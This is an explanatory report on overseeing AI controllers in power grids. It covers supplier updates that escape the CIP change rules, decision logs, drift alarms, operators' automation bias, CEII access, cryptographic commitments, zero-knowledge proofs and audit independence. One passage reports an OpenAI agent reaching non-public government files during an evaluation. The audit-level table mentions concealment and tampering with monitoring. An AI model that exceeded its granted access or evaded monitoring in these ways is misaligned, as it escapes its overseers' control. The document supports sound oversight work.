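FERC also reported that affiliates or contractors were controlling power stations for several operators from a single point. Each operator rated its own systems as low impact, but the combined generation met the criteria for a higher rating. FERC did not attribute this problem to AI, but a supplier that rents one learned controller to many small operators could create the same problem. If five operators with 400 MW each use the controller, one faulty update could misdirect 2,000 MW, and each operator's paperwork would describe only 400 MW.

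### Why a supplier's update can escape the rules

The CIP standards have a rule for managing changes, but its purpose is security. Under CIP-010-4, a company keeps a baseline for each protected system. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Tale of Two Baselines* says the baseline covers operating systems and firmware, other software, network ports and security patches. If a supplier replaces a model that runs on its own servers, the operator sees different advice, but none of these entries changes at the utility. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* gives two more examples: a supplier switching on a new feature in a product approved two years earlier, and an employee connecting an approved tool to new data.

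A network installed on the utility's own computers is more likely to appear in the baseline, as custom software. If it does, the utility must verify the source and integrity of the new file where the supplier provides a way to do so, as Ferris (2025) explains in *CIP-010-4 R1*. This guards against a forged or corrupted file, but the genuine supplier could still send a worse network.

The newer version of the standard drops the fixed list but leaves this gap. NERC's *CIP-010-5* requires companies to authorise changes that alter the behaviour of cyber security controls and to verify that those controls still work. A retrained network that blacks out Centre in every shortage does not alter any security control, so neither requirement applies. The gap is not surprising, because NERC (2024) says it rewrote the standard to accommodate virtualisation, in which several systems share one computer.

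The standard would be easy to extend. For the most critical systems, it already requires companies to test changes in an environment that closely resembles the real one and to document any differences between the two. NERC could apply the same requirements to changes that alter a control decision or the advice behind it.

In the meantime, utilities can protect themselves with contracts that require the supplier to give notice of every new version, keep the approved one available and let the utility refuse the update. The utility can also send the supplier's model a fixed set of test inputs every day and compare the answers with earlier ones. If an update changes the output for 1 per cent of the inputs from which the test set is drawn, a random set of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of revealing the change. This works better for dispatch networks, which should return the same answer each time,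 than for language models, whose answers may vary even without an update.

State regulators have started by asking utilities what AI they use. New York's audit order gave 12 utilities until 16 November 2026 to report every use of AI and the level of human oversight, according to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*. A member of the regulator's staff called this "step zero". The chair said that utilities would file reports twice a year, though the order requires only the first filings. A supplier can replace a model overnight, so regulators should require notice of significant changes as they happen rather than wait up to six months for the next report.

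A supplier may be slow to notice a problem. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian government website during an internal evaluation. OpenAI found out about eight weeks later, although it was running both the agent and the evaluation.

### The record of a decision

To explain a blackout, an investigator needs to know exactly what the controller received and what happened to its answer. The table gives a possible record for the evening when station B failed.

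| Entry | Example | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | North 60 MW, Centre 50, South 40; B unavailable; list of earlier cuts | Whether the model had correct information |
| Version | Fingerprints of the weights, code and settings | Which model to replay, and whether it had approval |
| Output | Cut 50 MW from Centre, before and after the repair step | Whether the network or the surrounding code chose the cut |
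| Override | None; the trusted monitor found no broken limit | Whether the fallback made the decision |
| Operator's action | Accepted the advice unchanged after 40 seconds | Whether a person had time to question it |
| Time | B fails at 18:00:04, advice at 18:00:07, acceptance at 18:00:47 | The order of events |

The record must contain the input values that reached the model, after any correction of missing or faulty readings. Otherwise a replay might give a different answer and leave the investigator unsure why. For a language model, the record should include the full text it received, any documents it retrieved, and its answer.

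Logged times need to come from a common, accurate clock. If the controller's clock was five seconds slow, the log would put the advice at 18:00:02, before the failure that prompted it. After the August 2003 blackout in North America, a US–Canadian task force had to reconstruct the sequence of events from thousands of records. Its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) recommended synchronised recorders because so many of the existing ones had unreliable times.

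These records are small enough to keep. On the European grid model, each decision has 4,895 demands and 1,445 station outputs. At four bytes per value, a year of decisions made every five minutes takes up about 2.7 gigabytes. The EU's six-month minimum is too short for records of shortages, because a pattern of unfair cuts might become visible only after dozens of emergencies. Operators should keep those records for at least as long as the controller remains in use.

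Most utilities could not produce such a record today, according to the expert Wilden quoted in October 2026. This is one person's judgement, so it does not establish how many utilities have the problem, but there are good reasons to expect it to be common. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, points out that an AI system's behaviour depends on data, configurations, policies and a model that may itself vary from run to run. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, says that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence. For example, a utility might have a record of the operator's actions while only its supplier has a record of the model version.

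A regulator could measure the quality of a utility's records by picking 60 past decisions at random and asking the utility to reproduce each one from them. If all 60 succeed, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the records are deficient. The regulator should test decisions made during shortages separately, because there are too few of them to appear in a random sample. Showing outsiders that nobody has altered the records requires further measures.

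### Setting an alarm for drift

Drift is a gradual change in a controller's inputs or performance. For economic dispatch, the proved gap is a convenient measure of drift, because the near-optimality check produces one for every decision and unfamiliar demand tends to widen it. Suppose the daily average gap during trial operation had a mean of 0.50 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points. If the daily figures are independent and normally distributed, an alarm at 0.70 per cent will go off by chance on 2.3 per cent of days, or about eight times a year.

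Raising the alarm threshold to 0.80 per cent nearly eliminates false alarms but delays real ones. If drift raises the mean to 0.60 per cent, an alarm set at 0.70 per cent takes 6 days on average to go off, and one set at 0.80 per cent takes 44.

A running total of small excesses, which statisticians call a CUSUM, does better. Each day the operator adds the gap minus 0.55 to the total, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. Gaps of 0.62, 0.58 and 0.65 per cent on the first three days would bring the total to 0.07, 0.10 and 0.20. The alarm goes off when the total passes 0.50.

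| Alarm | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a rise to 0.60 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Daily gap above 0.70 per cent | 44 days | 6 days |
| Daily gap above 0.80 per cent | 741 days | 44 days |
| Running total above 0.50 | about 930 days | 10 days |

For this size of drift, the running total is better than the alarm at 0.80 on both counts. But real days are not independent, so a cold week could raise the gap for several days in a row and set off the alarm without any lasting change. The company should therefore test the threshold on at least one full year of past data before the regulator approves it.

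Monitoring more quantities increases the number of false alarms. If the operator of the European grid model set a separate alarm at three standard deviations for each of the 4,895 demands, about seven would go off by chance every day, and engineers would soon ignore them. It is better to monitor a few totals closely and use the individual inputs to investigate any alarms.

After an alarm, the operator should check the model's fingerprint, the equipment register and the input ranges, which correspond to the three ways an approval goes out of date. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence of fairness, because if the penalties for all districts are equal, a network could start putting every cut on South without changing the gap. The auditor therefore needs a separate running total of each district's avoidable cuts.

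### How well people catch bad advice

Experiments give reason to doubt that a person advised by AI is a reliable final safeguard, though companies will often present one that way, since most AI on today's grids advises a person. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded to only 59 per cent of the events it failed to point out, while students without an aid responded to 97 per cent of those events.

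Experts too are susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists given a wrong suggestion chose the right category only 20 per cent of the time.

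Grid operators do different work and have other instruments to consult, so these percentages won't apply to them exactly, but a similar mistake has happened in a control room. On the day of the 2003 blackout, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without any alert. The operators did not realise this for more than an hour, even though other companies telephoned about problems with the lines. The software had given no warning, rather than bad advice, but the operators, like the students, took the lack of an alarm to mean that nothing was wrong.

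Suppose a controller gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 emergencies, and operators catch the same share of errors as the very experienced radiologists did. Dangerous advice would still get through in about one of every 1,800 emergencies. That improvement is worth having, but it is much smaller than a safety case would claim if it treated human approval as nearly infallible. Operators could catch an even smaller share of a reliable controller's errors, because people who hardly ever see an error have little reason to look for one.

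A year without overrides in service could mean that the advice was always good or that nobody checked it, so the company cannot judge supervision by counting overrides. It can instead measure how often operators catch bad advice by inserting known errors into exercises on a training simulator, never on the live grid. If operators catch 45 of 60 errors, the estimated detection rate is 75 per cent, give or take 11 points. The exercises should use realistic time pressure, and the errors should include unfair cuts as well as dangerous ones.

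Operators will do better if they have information that does not come from the model, such as the frequency, the line flows and the cuts that the regulator's division rule gives for the current shortage. With the proportional cuts of 20, 16.7 and 13.3 MW on the same screen, an operator could see within seconds that a recommendation to take all 50 MW from Centre was wrong. The company should repeat the exercises after each retraining, because operators who have learned to recognise the old network's mistakes may not recognise the new one's.

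## Publishing evidence that outsiders can check

With good records, an investigator can explain why Centre lost power on the evening station B failed. A resident of Centre can check that explanation only if the operator publishes that evening's demand, the network's output, the rule for dividing the cuts and perhaps the limits of the lines. Operators object that some of this information is a trade secret and that some of it would help an attacker. The first objection is weak for a grid company with no competitors, but the second applies to every operator.

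### The security argument

Six grid operators and eight utilities make the case for secrecy in *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Improvements to Protections for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information* (Indicated ISO/RTOs and Indicated Transmission Owners, 2026), which asks FERC for stricter rules. In 2022 hackers broke into Sargent & Lundy, an engineering firm that works on power projects, and exposed transmission data and model files. In April 2026 the US cybersecurity agency warned that hackers linked to Iran were exploiting internet-connected control devices in the energy and water industries. The petitioners argue that disclosures that look harmless individually may become dangerous when combined, and that AI will make combining them easier. One careless operator can also expose its neighbours, because a model of one grid usually contains details of the grids around it.

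A learned controller adds to the danger because an attacker with its weights and the line limits could search privately for the smallest false meter reading that makes it black out Centre, and would then need only one attempt on the real grid. Publication is also irreversible. Although a company can retrain a leaked network in days, transmission lines stay in place for decades.

None of the incidents in the petition began with a lawful release of information. This is only mildly reassuring, because FERC has restricted such releases since 2001. A stronger argument for publishing is that the danger depends on the data. An attacker would gain little from knowing how many megawatts each district lost last winter, and residents who lost power already know part of it. Secrecy also hinders oversight. GridLab (2026), a non-profit that advises on power grids, told Indiana's regulator that nobody can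 judge whether electricity rates are reasonable without knowing how companies calculated the capabilities of the equipment those rates paid for. It asked for models of the grid at congested times and the methods behind line ratings, some of which operators regard as sensitive.

### Who can obtain American grid data

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, FERC withdrew public documents that were likely to contain detailed specifications of critical infrastructure. In 2003 it created a way for people with a legitimate need to see such material (FERC, 2020). This protected material is now called critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII).

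The Code of Federal Regulations' *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020) covers specific engineering, vulnerability or design details that could help someone plan an attack, but not a site's location alone. A designation lasts up to five years, and FERC can renew it. States cannot release designated material under their own disclosure laws. A controller's weights and line limits could well qualify, but last winter's power-cut totals by district probably would not.

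Owners can obtain information about their own facilities, and a participant in a formal FERC case can ask the company that filed a document for the full version. Anyone else must explain in writing what they need the information for, why they cannot manage without it and whether something less sensitive would do. A FERC official gives the company at least five business days to comment, then weighs the need against the sensitivity. A requester who is refused can appeal to FERC's General Counsel and then go to court. FERC takes requests through an online form, and once its staff have verified a requester, the verification lasts for the rest of the calendar year.

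A resident of Centre could make a reasonable case for access, but would have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement restricts use of the information to the stated purpose and allows the resident to discuss it only with other authorised recipients. These restrictions continue after the designation lapses, until FERC lifts them. The resident might therefore discover that the controller broke the division rule but be unable to show the neighbours the evidence.

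A larger gap is that the rule covers only information that FERC or another federal agency has received or produced. A utility's shortage logs and network weights normally stay with the utility or its supplier. For material that a grid operator holds, the public depends on the operator's own procedure. ISO-NE's *Request CEII Access*, for example, allows one-off requests for material that New England's grid operator has not posted. New York's operator handles between 1,421 and 2,461 CEII requests a year, but most concern connecting new projects to the grid.

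The petitioners want recipients to attest that they follow specific security standards, and want requesters to ask the operator for material before they approach FERC. A university could meet such standards more easily than a resident could. The petitioners accept that researchers need timely access. They also point out that companies have an incentive to label material "confidential" instead of CEII, because the protection is similar and the penalties are milder. An operator can therefore keep a document private without showing that it would help an attacker.

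FERC could close much of the gap by requiring operators to file their audit evidence with it. Under the existing rule, a company that files CEII must justify the designation, separate the sensitive parts where feasible and supply a redacted public version where practicable. State regulators could set the same conditions for the utilities they audit.

### From a signed summary to full release

Operators and regulators can choose among several degrees of disclosure.

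| What they publish | What a stranger can check | What the stranger must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A signed summary of the audit | Who issued it, and that nobody has altered it | Every finding |
| Total cuts by district and season | The arithmetic, and rough agreement with satellite images | The underlying counts, and which cuts were avoidable |
| Individual decisions, after a delay | Whether each cut followed the division rule, and a floor on the cost of each dispatch | That the inputs are true, and any limits the operator withholds |
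| A public test grid | Whether the training method produces a controller that obeys the rules there | That the real controller, on the real grid, behaves the same way |
| Findings from a secure room | The researchers' methods, and whether separate teams agree | The data, and the honesty of the researchers |
| Everything, including weights and grid model | Every calculation in the audit | That the inputs were true and this network was in service |

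Totals are easy to publish and carry little risk if the areas are large enough. Totals for each of the 15 blocks would be riskier. A block with no cuts in ten emergencies probably supplies a protected site, and an attacker might not otherwise know which circuit feeds it.

The benefit of a delay depends on how quickly the data become outdated. A list of stations out of service is dangerous to publish that night and much less so a month later, but a line's capacity may stay the same for 30 years. An operator could therefore release demand, station output and power cuts after 30 days and withhold the line limits. Residents could then check whether the cuts in every shortage followed the rotation rule, and use prices to prove a lower bound on the cost of ordinary dispatch. Australia's published dispatch files show that releasing historical data is practical.

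A public test grid avoids the problem of sensitive data, but a company may not mention that the network tested on it is different from the one that runs the real grid. A network built for the European model's 4,895 demands cannot run on a test grid with 118 buses, so the company would have to train a second network by the same method. Outsiders could use the second network to find a fault in the method, such as copying a simplex solver's tendency to put a shortage on one or two districts, but not a fault in the weights used on the real grid.

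In a secure room, accredited researchers work with the real data and take out only results that someone has checked for sensitive details. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar arrangements for AI companies, modelled on company mergers, in which isolated teams examine each side's secrets. It also describes a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in which secure hardware protected both the model and the evaluators' tests, but the trial used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

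Regulators should normally require totals and delayed decisions to be published, with a secure room for questions that need the weights or the line limits. The division rule, the repair code and the proof checker should be fully public, because outsiders need them to interpret everything else. Releasing the weights together with an accurate grid model would help attackers too much to justify the little that residents would gain beyond the secure room's findings.

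### Committing to records before anyone asks for them

If a company has 30 days before it must publish its decisions, it can edit the records during that time. A cryptographic commitment exposes later edits. On the day of the decision, the company publishes a digital fingerprint of the record, a short string calculated from the file using a standard formula. The string does not reveal the record. When the company later releases the file, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and check that it matches the published one. Nobody knows a feasible way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

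An outsider can work out a short record from its fingerprint by trying every possibility. If the record contains only the cuts to North, Centre and South in whole megawatts, there are 61 × 51 × 41 = 127,551 possibilities. An outsider could calculate all their fingerprints in under a second and find the one that matches. To prevent this, the company adds a long secret random number to the record before calculating the fingerprint, and reveals the number along with the record.

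The optimiser makes a decision every five minutes, and one fingerprint can cover all 288 decisions in a day. The company calculates a fingerprint for each decision, joins the fingerprints in pairs, calculates a fingerprint for each pair, and repeats this until one is left. To show later that the six o'clock decision was in the log, it reveals that decision and nine fingerprints, which are enough to recalculate the final one. The other 287 decisions stay private. The company should send the daily fingerprint to the regulator and several independent archives, so that it cannot replace the fingerprint or show different versions to different people. During a shortage it should publish a fingerprint for each decision, because a daily one would leave it hours to edit the log before publishing.

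A company can commit to a network by publishing its fingerprint when the regulator approves it. Researchers in a secure room can later use the fingerprint to confirm that they have the approved file. The regulator can also publish a fingerprint of its secret test scenarios before the company submits a network, so that the company can later verify that the regulator did not invent harder scenarios after seeing the network.

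A commitment proves only that the record has not changed since the company published the fingerprint. If the company wrote a false record, the fingerprint will still match it.

### Proving what a hidden network computed

A company that has published a cryptographic commitment to its network's weights, but will not reveal them, can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince outsiders that the network with those weights produced a particular output. The proof discloses nothing else about the weights.

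Many such proofs rely on a technique called sumcheck. Take a company that has committed to cuts of 2, 3, 5 and 10 MW in four blocks and wants to prove that they add up to 20 MW. It uses a formula that gives the four cuts when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1:

*h*(*x*, *y*) = 2 + 3*x* + *y* + 4*xy*.

The check then goes as follows:

1. The company adds *h*(*x*, 0) and *h*(*x*, 1) and sends the result, 5 + 10*x*. The checker puts in 0 and 1, gets 5 and 15, and confirms that they add up to 20.
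2. The checker picks a random number, say *x* = 7, for which the line gives 75. The company sends *h*(7, *y*) = 23 + 29*y*. At 0 and 1 this gives 23 and 52, which add up to 75.
3. The checker picks another random number, say *y* = 4, for which the second line gives 139. The company uses its commitment to prove the value of *h* at the single point (7, 4), which is also 139.

If the company had claimed a total of 21, it would have had to send a false line in the first step. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, so the false line would almost certainly give the wrong value at the checker's random number, and the error would carry through to the last step. Real systems choose from more than 10⁷⁵ numbers, so a false claim has practically no chance of passing. With a million values instead of four, the checker needs only 20 rounds. The lines in this example reveal something about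 the cuts, so real systems add random terms to hide them. Real systems also derive the checker's random numbers from a fingerprint of the proof so far, so the company can publish one proof for everybody.

Each layer of a neural network is mostly sums of weights multiplied by inputs, so the same technique applies. The proof reduces a claim about the output to a claim about the previous layer, and so on back to the inputs. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) speeds this up by splitting the network into parts and proving them in parallel. Neighbouring parts share a commitment to the values that pass between them, so the company cannot change those values between one part and the next.

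### How long the proofs take

Proving a network's result takes far more computing than running the network. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) estimates that general-purpose proving takes 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much computing as normal execution. Proving programs designed for neural networks are much faster. In the tests by Sanjaya and colleagues, the language model GPT-2 took 0.095 seconds to process 64 tokens (pieces of text). An earlier program took 147.7 seconds to prove the result, and theirs took 30.6 seconds, still about 320 times as long as running the model. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) reports proving up to six times faster than a general-purpose framework for machine learning.

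The figures for a program called zkPyTorch come from the survey *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). The other results in the table come from Sanjaya and colleagues, who used a machine with 192 processor cores. The machines differed, so the times can be compared only roughly.

| Network | Parameters | Program | Time to make one proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier | 15 million | zkPyTorch | 2.2 seconds |
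| VGG16 | 15 million | zkComposer | 20.6 seconds |
| GPT-2, 64 tokens | about 124 million | zkComposer | 30.6 seconds |
| Llama 3, one token | 8 billion | zkPyTorch | 150 seconds |

In the largest pair of networks that Klamkin and colleagues trained, the network that chooses the dispatch has only about 1.8 million of the 7.4 million weights. VGG16 also uses each weight many times as it scans a picture, while a dispatch network like this one uses each weight once. A proof for one dispatch should therefore take less than the 20.6 seconds for VGG16, and would fit easily into the five minutes between decisions. Even at 20.6 seconds each, one machine could prove a year's 105,120 decisions in 25 days. Checking a VGG16 proof took under three milliseconds, so a resident with similar equipment could check a year of proofs in about five minutes.

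For large batches of studies, the proofs would take more time than the network saves. Proving 240,000 dispatches at 20.6 seconds each would take 57 days, while a conventional solver can compute them all in 711 seconds. The company could instead prove a random sample, chosen by someone else after it has committed to all the results.

Language models are a harder case. At 150 seconds per token, a 500-token recommendation from the 8-billion-parameter model would take almost 21 hours to prove, which might be fast enough for an investigation but not for an emergency. The most capable models are even larger. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the four AI vendors it examined offers such proofs, and rates the method as needing more research before anyone can use it at that scale.

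A company can also prove that a hidden network has a property. It could publish 1,000 test shortages and prove that the committed network's cuts obey the division rule in each. At 20.6 seconds per proof, this would take less than six hours. To show that a limit holds on every input, the company could in principle formally verify the committed weights and prove that a public checker accepts the verification log, though proving this for a long log would take a lot of computation.

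These proof systems calculate with whole numbers and approximate smooth curves with tables, so the network on the grid should use the same arithmetic, or the proof will cover a slightly different network. The proof should include the repair step, because the stations receive the repaired dispatch. Most importantly, it must refer to the commitment in the regulator's approval, because otherwise it shows only that some network produced the output, not that the approved network did.

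### What the proofs leave open

Like the near-optimality check, a zero-knowledge proof does not check the inputs the company supplies, so it would not reveal that the operator had understated station A's available output. With signed readings, the company can prove that the inputs came from the meters. The owner of station A could also sign its declared output, and would have a reason to object if the operator used a lower figure. Neither measure detects a faulty meter.

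The company could also run the approved network to produce proofs and a different one to control the grid. No calculation on published data can rule this out, but outsiders can compare the proved output with what happened. Suppose the approved network would have cut 20, 16.7 and 13.3 MW, but the network in service cut all 50 MW from Centre. The company could prove only the first set of cuts, and every household in Centre would know that those were not the cuts made. For ordinary dispatch, the stations can compare the published outputs with the instructions they received. If the two always match, it hardly matters which network was running, since the grid received the approved network's decisions. The record also has to show any change an operator made to those decisions, because a legitimate override would otherwise look like fraud.

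These comparisons are possible only if people outside the company hold some of the evidence. Otherwise, the public has to rely on an auditor.

### When the company certifies itself

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how badly relying on manufacturers' own assessments can go wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, who assess their employer's aircraft on the FAA's behalf. This is practical because these engineers know the design and the FAA could not easily hire enough people to replace them.

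The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down. An early version could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. During development, Boeing raised this limit to 2.5 degrees and extended the software to low-speed flight. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. Some FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. The software acted on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings made it push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and that as a result the pilots' manuals did not mention it.

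Delegation was only one cause, because the design itself was dangerous and a regulator's own engineers might have missed the danger. But the people best placed to raise the alarm worked for the company that wanted approval. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the responding Boeing employees who did the delegated work said they had perceived undue pressure. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the people manufacturers choose for the role.

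If each safety assessment had included a fingerprint of the software, anyone who checked would easily have seen that the assessment no longer matched the aircraft, but the fingerprint would not have ensured that anyone checked. Europe's self-assessment for infrastructure systems delegates more than the American arrangement did, because no authority has to approve the result.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

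If a company selects and pays its auditor, the auditor may soften a finding to win the next contract, even if the current fee does not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry levy could pay instead, though they acknowledge that evidence on these alternatives is limited. They also want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company, and waiting periods before people move between the auditor and the company. New York can already choose a utility's auditor and bill the utility, which avoids the problem because the utility does not decide who gets the next contract.

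Brundage and colleagues also propose four assurance levels, so that readers know how much an audit could have detected. They designed the levels for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI, but most of the distinctions apply to a grid controller.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks or a few months; queries and some documents | Any deliberate concealment |
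| 2, moderate | Months; some internal values, samples of logs, staff interviews | Long-running concealment, and faults outside the samples |
| 3, high | Several years; weights, continuous monitoring, any record the auditor asks for | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

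When they wrote in January 2026, they considered the first level achievable, expected the second to become so by the middle of the year, and thought the fourth infeasible. They roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the highest two. Auditing one dispatch network should cost less than auditing a whole AI company, and full access to a 30-megabyte file is easy to arrange. Even at $1 million, a second-level audit would cost a utility with a million customers one dollar per customer.

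A regulator should aim for at least level 2 before a learned controller sheds load, and for level 3 once it acts without human involvement. The published report should state the level, because "We found no unfair pattern" is weak evidence after three weeks of queries but fairly strong evidence after three years of access to the weights and logs.

The right to publish is as important as the choice of auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that in some cases regulators should receive the full report, while the company publishes a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. They would let the company correct factual errors first and send disputes about redactions to arbitration. They cite a precedent in which METR, an evaluation organisation, read a company's unredacted safety document and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

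For a public utility, the auditor should publish the summary directly. The company should be able to request a redaction only on stated grounds, such as a specific risk of attack, and the regulator should decide. The summary should give the reason for each redaction, so that residents can tell whether a line limit or an audit finding has been removed. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should say so in the report and draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do when a client withholds its accounts.
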